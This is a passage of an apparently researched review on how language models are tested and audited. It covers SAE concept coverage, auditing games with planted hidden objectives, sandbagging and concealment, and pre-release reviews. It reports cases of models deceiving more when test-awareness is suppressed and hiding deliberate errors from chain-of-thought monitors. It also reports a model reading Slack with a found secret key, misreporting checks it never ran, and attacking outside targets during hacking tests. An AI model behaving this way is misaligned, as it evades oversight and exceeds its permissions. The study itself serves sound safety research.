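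The method runs each question *i* through the model and records *s*<sub>c,i</sub>, the average activity of concept *c* per word-piece. For a benchmark *b* and a dictionary of *K* concepts, the two scores are

$$\text{coverage}_b(c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i \in b} s_{c',i}}, \qquad \text{performance}_b(c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_{i \in b} s_{c,i}},$$

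where *m*<sub>i</sub> is the model's mark on the question, from 0 to 1. A coverage of 1 means that the concept gets as much activity as the average concept. Performance is an average of the marks in which a question counts for more if the concept is more active on it.

Suppose a benchmark has three questions, and the concept "kidney disease" has an activity of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 on them. If the model gets only the second one wrong, the model's performance on the concept is (0.1 + 0.3)/1.0 = 0.4. If the average concept has a total activity of 4, coverage is 1.0/4 = 0.25. Bohacek and colleagues then average each score across all benchmarks.

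They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. Most concepts had low coverage, and a few had very high coverage. One of the best covered was "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". Another 314 of the 45,199 labeled concepts (about 0.7%) were missing altogether.

One of the missing concepts was "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". A model should do this when someone asks about another dose without giving the time of the last one, and several models handled that situation badly in the dosing test by Kousar and colleagues. The method also found that computer security is among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. Bohacek and colleagues point out that none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a security project.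 Both findings are useful leads that a developer can confirm by reading the questions.

A concept's presence in the benchmarks is much harder to interpret than its absence. None of the ten benchmarks focuses on medicine, but more than 99% of the concepts still counted as present, because a concept needs only a little activity somewhere in the text. The performance scores have the same problem. One of the concepts on which Llama scored highest was "Iteration or traversal through sequences in programming", although none of the ten is a coding benchmark. The model must have done well on other questions that activated this concept, which is weak evidence that it can write a loop.

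Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score badly because it appears in the hardest questions. If "kidney disease" came up only in questions that also required a long calculation, a low score could reflect poor arithmetic.

The scores don't depend much on which questions are included. The researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the questions each time, and the standard deviation was only 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. This stability doesn't show that the scores measure what they are meant to measure.

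### When almost everything is a gap

Bohacek and colleagues checked the method by comparing it with two tools that use only a model's answers. One is garak, which sends a model prompts designed to expose security and safety problems. The other is AutoDetect, in which three language-model agents write questions, look for weaknesses and adapt the questions to what they find. The researchers used another language model to match each tool's categories to SAE concepts.

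| Comparison | Categories | Gaps found by the other tool | Of these, also found by Competency Gaps | All gaps found by Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| garak, Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| AutoDetect, Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |

The paper reports the matches as 100%, 100% and 98% agreement. This is much less impressive in light of the last column, which adds up the paper's figures. In the comparison with AutoDetect, the method labelled 115 of 116 categories as gaps. Picking 115 categories at random would match 42.6 of AutoDetect's 43 gaps on average. AutoDetect had found a weakness in the one category that the method did not label as a gap.

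The high numbers may come from the counting method. A category could apparently qualify as a gap even if the model did well on some of its concepts, so a category with many concepts would nearly always qualify. Thin coverage could raise the numbers further, because if a concept is active in only one question and the model gets it wrong, the model scores zero on that concept.

The method also labelled more than 8,000 concepts outside garak's categories, nearly a fifth of the dictionary, as gaps in Llama. Some of these are probably real weaknesses, but a developer would need to write new questions for each concept to find out which. The comparison gives no reason to think that these concepts would produce more errors than the others.

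### How far to trust the dictionary

Bohacek and colleagues say their method can detect only concepts in the SAE's dictionary. If the SAE has no feature for drug interactions, the method won't detect that a test suite has no questions about them. This is the same limitation as the missing maximum dose in the short program, except that a programmer can read the whole program, while nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts.

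*Less is Enough* (2026) measures a dataset's coverage by counting how many of the task-relevant sparse autoencoder (SAE) features active in a reference dataset are also active in it. The paper proves that this count measures coverage exactly, whereas a method that groups similar texts can mark a feature as covered when it is missing. But the paper defines coverage in terms of SAE features, so the result depends on those features being the right things to count.

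Rewording a text can also change which features are active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that is active on one text stays active on a paraphrase. They studied a common type of SAE that keeps only the *k* highest-scoring features at each word-piece. In GPT-2, common features stayed active on at least 95% of paraphrases. Rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of word-pieces, stayed active only 64.5% of the time when *k* was 32 and 49.7% when *k* was 128.

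The cause was competition for the *k* places. Rare features often rank just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording can let another feature displace them. The features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Increasing *k* made the SAE's copy of the model's activity more accurate, so a developer who chose the dictionary with the smallest copying error could end up with less reliable rare features.

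For example, a "kidney disease" feature might be active on a question that uses those words but inactive on one that mentions "renal impairment". If the feature has a 50% chance of missing a question about renal impairment, a suite with only one such question is as likely as not to appear to have none. With five such questions, and an independent chance of missing each, the chance of missing them all falls to about 3%. These false alarms are therefore mostly a problem for concepts with very few questions, and the developer can catch them by searching the suite for synonyms.

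Huang and colleagues added a training step that made rare features stay active 8.8 percentage points more often. They note that some features may properly respond to wording, so a paraphrase should switch them off. Most of their measurements come from GPT-2, so the rates may differ for the Llama dictionary. They excluded features active on fewer than 0.5% of word-pieces from these averages because there was too little data on them. Many medical concepts are probably that rare in ordinary text.

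Developers have no dependable way to pick the most complete dictionary. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests because nobody knows a language model's true features. Chanin examined six of the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. In some settings, scores on those two tests got worse as an SAE received more training.

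The other tests were better but noisy. Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design, three times each, and calculated 34 scores for them. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured how well the SAE copied the model's activity. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs.

Chanin also used artificial data with 16,384 known features, and trained SAEs with room for only 4,096. This setup shows why a high coverage score can mislead. Even if such an SAE learned 4,096 of the features perfectly, a test suite that activated all 4,096 would score 100% but might leave the other 12,288 untested. With a real model, the developer wouldn't know how many features the SAE lacked.

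As another check, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network kept its random starting values. These versions reproduced the model's activity only modestly less accurately. When researchers used five features at a time to classify texts, the gap was 3% to 8%. A version that could slightly adjust its random dictionary of features sometimes matched or beat the fully trained SAEs.

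Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model actually uses. Some features are still meaningful, since changing them has changed models' answers in other experiments. Anyone proposing a coverage score should also calculate it with a partly random dictionary. If both versions predict the model's failures equally well, the learned concepts add nothing to the prediction.

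### Concepts that never appear together

Even a perfect dictionary would leave a bigger problem unsolved. Suppose a medical chatbot's test suite includes these questions, and the model answers them all correctly.

| Question | Child | Kidney disease | Paracetamol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen can a 20 kg child take? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a 60-year-old with kidney disease take naproxen? | No | Yes | No |
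| How much paracetamol can a healthy adult take in a day? | No | No | Yes |

The suite covers all three concepts, and the model performs perfectly on each. But no test combines any two of them. The model might calculate a child's dose of paracetamol from body weight and ignore the child's kidney disease, and this failure would not show up in the scores.

Suppose the tester adds a question about paracetamol for a child with kidney disease, and the model gets it wrong. If each concept is equally active whenever it appears, performance on all three concepts falls from 1 to 0.5. The scores would be the same if the model had three separate weaknesses, so the tester would have to read the questions to see that the combination was the problem.

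A tester could count pairs as well as single concepts, but the numbers grow quickly. With 45,199 concepts, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{45{,}199 \times 45{,}198}{2} \approx 1.02 \text{ billion},$$

and there are about 15 trillion triples. One prompt can cover many pairs at once. If 100 concepts are active in a prompt, it contains 4,950 pairs, so covering every pair would take at least 206,000 prompts. The real number would be far higher, because common pairs would appear again and again while others hardly ever came up.

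Most of these pairs, such as Manchester football and palindromes, are not worth testing. A pharmacist could choose 200 concepts that matter for dosing, which make 19,900 pairs. A question that combined five of these concepts would cover ten pairs, so covering all the pairs would take at least 1,990 questions, which is realistic. The example above needs a triple, however, and covering all 1.3 million triples would take at least 131,000 questions, which is too many for experts to check.

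If the dictionary had a feature for a combination, such as "medicines for children with kidney disease", its absence from the tests would be as easy to see as any other gap. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more specific features, but no dictionary can have one for every combination that might matter.

Testing a combination once also doesn't show how the model handles it in every case. The model might answer correctly for a child of 20 kg and wrongly for one of 12 kg, even though both questions would activate much the same concepts. It might also use a different internal process when the question is reworded.

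### When to act on a coverage score

A low coverage score is useful because a developer can check it. If the score for "kidney disease" is close to zero, the developer can search the test suite for kidney questions and write some if there are none. The check takes a few minutes, so the method can be wrong fairly often and still be worth using.

A high coverage score isn't enough reason to stop testing. The questions may activate a concept without testing it, the dictionary may lack the concept that matters, or the failure may need a combination of concepts that the questions never activated together. Testing on a random sample of users' prompts can also put an upper limit on the failure rate, which coverage can't do. A model could fail on 1% or 20% of real questions even if the test suite covers 99% of concepts.

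The studies so far don't show whether concept coverage finds more dangerous errors than simpler ways of choosing questions. A developer could test this by writing 1,000 dosing questions about the concepts with the lowest coverage, having a pharmacist write another 1,000 without seeing the coverage scores, and drawing a third 1,000 at random from users' questions. The developer could then compare how many wrong doses each set revealed, and how many of those the other two sets missed.

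## Audits of models with planted faults

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a fault into a model, and auditors who don't know what the fault is search for it. The researchers then compare how often auditors succeed with and without white-box tools. Because the researchers know which fault they planted, they can count misses as well as finds, which makes it easier to compare testing methods.

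In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game on a model they had trained to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training, and to hide that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one model and four teams, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

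The game also had no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models. Two deliberately did badly on tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Given 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

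### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model as the auditor, which let them repeat the auditing game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, turn up in almost any conversation, while others appear only when a particular topic comes up. One is inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety, a hallucination with a narrow trigger. Another is writing flawed reward functions (the programs that score an AI system during training), so that a system could get a high score without doing its task.

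The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this audit 16 times for each model and each set of tools. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The most useful additions were three black-box tools. The first has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, the second has it write the user's next message, and the third forces its answer to begin with chosen words. These tools did not help when the auditor had to write every prompt itself, but they helped a lot when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. The success rate then rose to 58.0% with text continuation, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with forced openings.

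The auditor also tried five white-box tools:

- SAE features
- an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity
- the *logit lens*, which translates activity partway through a model into the words it points towards
- steering the model towards honesty
- steering it towards the kind of answer that follows a forced confession

Their effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour and how they had trained the model not to admit to it.

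| Behaviour planted with | Concealment trained with | Average change in success from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Good examples only | Up 6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations showing it | Good examples only | Less than 1 point (both near 34%) |
| Documents describing it | Good and bad examples | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations showing it | Good and bad examples | Down 3.8 points |

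Averaged over all four kinds of model, the white-box tools made almost no difference. Much of the reason is that steering towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor investigated them. The other four tools must have averaged about three points better than chat alone, which is still far behind the best black-box tools.

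SAEs clearly helped in one case. Some of the models were sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a user mentioned specific legislation. On one version, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, which directed it towards questions about AI policy. But it found it in 15 runs with either text continuation or forced openings, neither of which involves looking inside the model.

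The auditor also made poor use of some evidence from inside a model. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the auditor mostly responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

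The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the tools did not use equal resources. The 25,000-token limit didn't include what the tools returned, so a single call to one of the winning tools could add answers to 100 custom prompts. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle covered only a fixed set of 50 general prompts. A tool that read the model's activations on the same 100 varied prompts might have done better. The results mainly support trying many different prompts.

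### Why the training method mattered

A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own hidden behaviour learns a verbal description of that behaviour. Tools that turn internal activity into words can pick up this description, and so can a tool that prompts the model to continue a document. A model trained on example conversations learns to carry out the behaviour, but may not contain a description of it for these tools to find.

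This also affects the winning tool, text continuation, which succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of model trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. On the hardest kind, trained on conversations and bad examples of confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

An auditor of a real model doesn't know which of these models it resembles. A developer who had tried tools such as SAEs only on the easiest models would have concluded that they help modestly, and might then have relied on them where they do harm.

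### The same ten answers for every method

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled resource use more strictly. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. In one scenario, the model uses ten facts about a car, such as its age, colour and horsepower, to decide whether to buy it. The rule depends on one to four of these facts, with a cutoff for each numerical one.

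Every method gets the secretive model's answers to the same ten random cases, and some also get the output of one white-box tool on those cases. GPT-5.1 uses this information to guess the rule, and another language model applies the guess to 90 new cases. The score is how often these predictions match the secretive model's decisions, so this tests how well a method finds a boundary.

Zhong and colleagues also varied what the models say about themselves. A third of them explain their decisions truthfully, a third give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third have no training in explaining. This matters because a white-box tool can look useful when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking. The researchers prove a limit on what a tool can add:

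$$0 \le A(D,V,W) - A(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

Here *A* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. *D* is the ten cases and answers, *V* is the model's explanation, and *W* is the tool's output. *I* measures how much information *W* adds about the model's answer *Y* to a new case *X*, given *D*, *V* and *X*. If the explanation states the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the accuracy.

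| Information added to the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they didn't, two white-box methods gained about three to five points. One used gradients to measure how strongly each fact pushed the answer towards yes or no. The other, *relevance patching*, is a refined way of calculating much the same thing. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing didn't help.

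To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured what makes a tool's score for a fact high or low. Whether the fact was part of the secret rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most 2.3% for the SAE methods and the logit lens. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it. The SAE methods and the logit lens could detect that the prompt mentioned horsepower, but not that horsepower decided the answer.

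Even relevance patching was better at finding the relevant facts than at finding the cutoffs. For rules with four facts, its F1 score for naming the right facts was 57%, compared with 34% for the ten answers alone. But it correctly predicted only 61% of new decisions, compared with 57% for the ten answers alone and about half for guessing. In the dosing case, this would be like learning that body weight and kidney disease both matter without learning the weight at which the doses go wrong.

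Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple baseline program that works without access to the model's internals. It generates many rules of the right form that fit the ten answers, then takes a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about the same as gradients and close to relevance patching. Knowing the rule's form was therefore about as useful as having access to the model's internals, but nobody knows what form the rule behind a wrong dose would take.

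The advantage of looking inside the model also depends on how hard its answers are to check. With only three cases, relevance patching scored about ten points higher than the plain answers when the models gave no truthful explanation, and the gap narrowed as the number of cases grew. More sampling may be the better choice if a developer can check another thousand login pages automatically, but the internal evidence is more useful when a pharmacist has to judge every answer.

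### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited each flagged prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

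One of the behaviours was a coding mistake. In 26 of 30 answers explaining an animation script, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the function call returns numbers from 2 to 11. The mistake came from the names of the function's two parameters, `max` and `min`. When the agent renamed them `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these results into a prediction test. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a description of an edit, then estimates the chance that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Of the audits here, this comes closest to predicting a capability boundary, because the task is to predict whether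 a small change to a prompt crosses that boundary.

The predictor could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes a piece of internal activity in ordinary prose. None of these tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 edits for Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and no change was statistically significant. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had another model work overnight to optimise how the predictor used each tool, but this did not help.

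The tools nearly always described both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they left out the link between them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The predictor had to infer the cause from two concepts appearing near each other, which it could already do by reading the conversation.

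This is strong evidence against three particular tools, and it fits the poor results of SAEs and the logit lens in Zhong and colleagues' tests. It is weaker evidence against interpretability as a whole, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't try gradients or relevance patching. They also ruled out any method that changes the model's activity, since such a method comes close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. That rule excludes the kind of intervention Huang and colleagues used to predict errors on unfamiliar prompts.

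Each behaviour also had to occur in at least 30% of answers to the original prompt, so the test would have excluded a wrong dose that appears once in a thousand answers. The researchers removed cases without a clear cause.

The editing procedure itself may be more useful to a developer. It cost about two dollars in fees for each behaviour, excluding the cost of running the model under study, and it often identified a trigger that few testers would have guessed. It has to start from a failure that somebody has already seen, but it can then help find which inputs cause that failure and which don't, without access to the model's internals.

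### Planted faults and natural ones

Unintended errors, such as giving wrong doses, presumably come from gaps and contradictions in a model's enormous training text, whereas researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model on one subject. That brief training can leave traces that a natural fault would lack. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An auditor can find the word by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. This method wouldn't work for the `randomNum` mistake, because its cause was in the prompt.

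In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method used to plant a behaviour affects whether an audit can identify it. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion weights each. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often. They then tested whether an investigator that didn't know the behaviour could identify it with an activation oracle.

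The oracle led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was only 10.8% for the most realistic method, in which the researchers worked the behaviour into the data from the model's original training, and 16.3% for models that had learned the behaviour by imitating the answers of another altered model. The same behaviour at the same strength can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to find, depending on how it was trained into the model. The models were tiny and the behaviours harmless, so the exact percentages wouldn't carry over to a commercial model, but the low score for the most realistic method is a reason not to rely on the higher ones.

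Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny the planted behavior. A natural fault, such as giving a wrong dose, isn't concealed, so a pharmacist who asks the right question will see the error.

Planting faults is the only way to count how many an audit misses. Suppose an audit of an ordinary model finds 12 kinds of dosing error. Nobody knows whether the model has 13 kinds or 130, so nobody can judge how thorough the audit was. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, which used planted faults, even the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. Developers who use these methods in their own reviews have no comparable figure for an ordinary model.

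Even the list of planted faults is incomplete, because an altered model has other faults too. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 records of their audits and found that some models had sometimes continued past their answer and written the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the records. The cause was an error in the training data, which they corrected before repeating the experiments.

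Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on the same behaviour planted in many different ways, including some that are hard to detect. That would give a fairer range of scores, but it wouldn't show where natural faults fall within that range.

### An experiment that could settle the choice

A developer choosing between white-box methods and more sampling needs to know which predicts more natural failures for the same money. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should predict failures nobody has yet seen. A fair experiment could apply that standard to every method.

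The researchers would choose a model and stop changing it. One team would test it by sampling alone, and a second could also use its internals. Both teams would get the same budget, which would have to cover computing, expert time and building tools such as SAEs. The teams would also need the same background material, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the results of automated audits can depend on the context the auditor gets.

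Each team would then submit a procedure that gives any prompt a probability of failure, and could not change the procedure afterward. Over the following months, the researchers would collect a random sample of users' prompts and check the model's answers. They would run both procedures on all of these prompts, including the ones the model answered correctly, so that a team couldn't win by predicting failure everywhere. Relying on users' complaints instead would miss the errors that users don't notice, which are the most dangerous when the error is a wrong dose.

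If one team flags 35% of the later failures and the other flags 45%, the researchers would need roughly 370 failures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and fewer if the teams tend to flag the same ones. The failures should be distinct rather than rewordings of a few. A model that fails on 5% of prompts would produce 370 failures in about 7,400 answers. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would take 370,000 answers, far too many for pharmacists to check. It would be better to start with insecure code, which software can check.

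Such an experiment could also give a rough idea of what both teams had missed. If one team finds *a* kinds of failure, the other finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, an estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}.$$

If one team lists 20 kinds of failure, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so five would remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every kind of failure is equally easy to find. In practice, some are much easier to find than others, and both teams would tend to find those, which makes the estimate too low. Failures found later would show by how much.

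## Use of interpretability in reviews before release

The available evidence on commercial models comes from what developers publish about their own reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI release a *system card* with each major model, a document describing how they trained and tested it. Anthropic has examined the internals of several of its 2026 models before release, mainly to study deception and whether a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its largest published test of the model replayed real work from its own staff.

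### Models that recognise a test

Testing by sampling assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can break that assumption. Some models write that they may be in a test in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they produce before answering, and testers can count these remarks. But a model may also recognize a test without writing about it, and then only its internal activity would show this.

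For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features in its alignment assessment, the part of the review that checks whether a model deceives people or acts against their wishes. It did similar work on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that model's card, Anthropic trained an SAE on activity about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that affected its behaviour, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "unsafe/risky code patterns". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's later training and checked them for features related to deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task).

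The most informative result comes from Claude Opus 4.7. Allthings.how reports that fewer than 1% of the transcripts in Anthropic's basic behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. When Anthropic then suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models. Ordinary sampling could not have shown this, because it leaves those representations in place.

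Suppose a model deceives the user in 2 of 1,000 test conversations, and in 10 of 1,000 when researchers suppress its awareness of the test. That awareness may have reduced deception, in which case the first figure underestimates how often the model would deceive users after release. Or the suppression may have disrupted something else. To tell these apart, researchers can change the model's activations by the same amount in a random direction. If that produces only 3 deceptive conversations in 1,000, the first explanation is much more likely.

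Even then, a developer would still have to find the prompts that lead to deception. The result is useful because it shows that the measured failure rate is unreliable. It also doesn't seem to have delayed the model's release. Anthropic noted that the finding needed more work, and allthings.how reports that the company had not fully resolved it before release.

Interpretability helped Anthropic explain behaviour it had already observed in Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic says its analyses indicate that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching the model that such actions are wrong would probably not be enough to prevent them. Anthropic also found that the model had significant awareness of being evaluated, which it did not always put into words.

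### Replaying real work before release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no results from Astra's internal activity, although it calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought doesn't require access to the model's weights or internal activity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the replay test under the name "deployment simulation". The researchers took 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They left each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new final turn. Because the agent uses tools, another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace.

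An automated monitor then rated each new turn from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A rating of 4 meant the action was part of a broader misaligned plan.

| Result on the 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Rated 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
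| Rated 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning mentions a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The drop from 73 to 34 is too large to be chance if the flags are independent. A test of 1,000 tasks would have produced about one serious flag for each model, too few to tell them apart. In one flagged case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a service's secret key in its settings and used the key to read Slack messages without asking for permission. Searching for credentials was one of the behaviours that the monitor flagged more often in Astra than in Sol.

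Replay takes its prompts from actual use, which partly addresses the problem that users' prompts differ from the test's. None of the 54,218 tasks was rated 4, so by the rule of three the rate is below about 0.0055%, or one in 18,000. But this bound applies only to tasks like those of OpenAI's employees, and only if the monitor would recognise an action that warrants a 4. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use, since outside customers use the model differently.

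The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge compared each new turn with the original and tried to pick the real one, it picked Astra's 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But replaying only the last turn can't show how a whole conversation would have gone with the new model, and people may give a more capable model tasks that they never gave the old one.

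Astra's awareness of tests is another complication. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model's reasoning showed signs of this awareness. That is reassuring, but the exclusion covers only awareness that the models put into words. Measuring unstated awareness would take something like Anthropic's work on internal representations.

The monitor also judged misalignment from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. Less revealing reasoning could therefore explain part of the drop in flags, although actions such as using a secret key would still be visible. OpenAI is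 investigating methods based on internal activity as an alternative.

### Wrong doses and insecure code

The replay test covered unauthorised or dishonest actions, and a wrong dose is usually neither. OpenAI tested for factual errors separately. It collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model, then checked whether Astra made any error in the same conversation and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. Because the test relies on users' reports, it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

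OpenAI also used HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, and a version for clinicians called HealthBench Professional. Astra scored 64.7 on the clinicians' version, up from 60.5 for Sol, with both scores adjusted for answer length. On another version, HealthBench Consensus, both models scored 95.5. These averages help compare models but don't show which medicines or patients a model gets wrong.

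OpenAI measured how often the models misreported their coding work, for example by reporting checks they hadn't run. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol did this about four times as often as Astra. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, Sol weakened security 8.1% of the time and Astra never did when they had no instructions about when to ask for approval. Neither test measures whether a login page the models write has an exploitable flaw.

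These are all black-box tests, and Anthropic's work on model internals, described above, concerns alignment. The part of that work closest to insecure code is the feature in Mythos Preview labelled "unsafe/risky code patterns". To help map failures, the feature would have to predict flaws before the model writes any code, and the label alone doesn't show whether it does.

There is a reasonable case for these priorities, because looking inside a model is more valuable when reviewers can learn less from its output. A pharmacist can recognise a wrong dose by reading the model's answer, but nobody can tell from a polite answer whether the model would have behaved differently outside a test.

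Replay would be harder for doses than for coding tasks. If a pharmacist took two minutes per answer, checking 54,218 answers would take about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year. OpenAI could replay so many tasks because a model graded them. A developer could grade doses the same way and have a pharmacist check a random sample of the grades.

### No failures in one test, many in another

The reviews of Astra also show that a clean result proves little about a slightly different situation. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to solve extremely hard hacking challenges while a server it had no permission to attack offered an easier way to cheat. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on that server in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

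The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested similar behaviour with a different setup. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment that seemed to have been connected to the internet by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, for example by inventing identities and trying to get malicious code into open-source software.

| Test of Astra | Runs with the unwanted behaviour |
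|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks a planted server | 0% |
| AISI: instructions don't mention the internet | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| AISI: instructions rule out the internet more explicitly | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

A developer who had run only the first test might have concluded that Astra stays within the limits of a hacking task. A change in the instructions then made a thirtyfold difference within AISI's own test. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. The method Anthropic used on Opus 4.7 could help find out. If researchers suppressed Astra's representation of being in a simulation and the attacks stopped, that would suggest the model attacked because it thought the environment was simulated.

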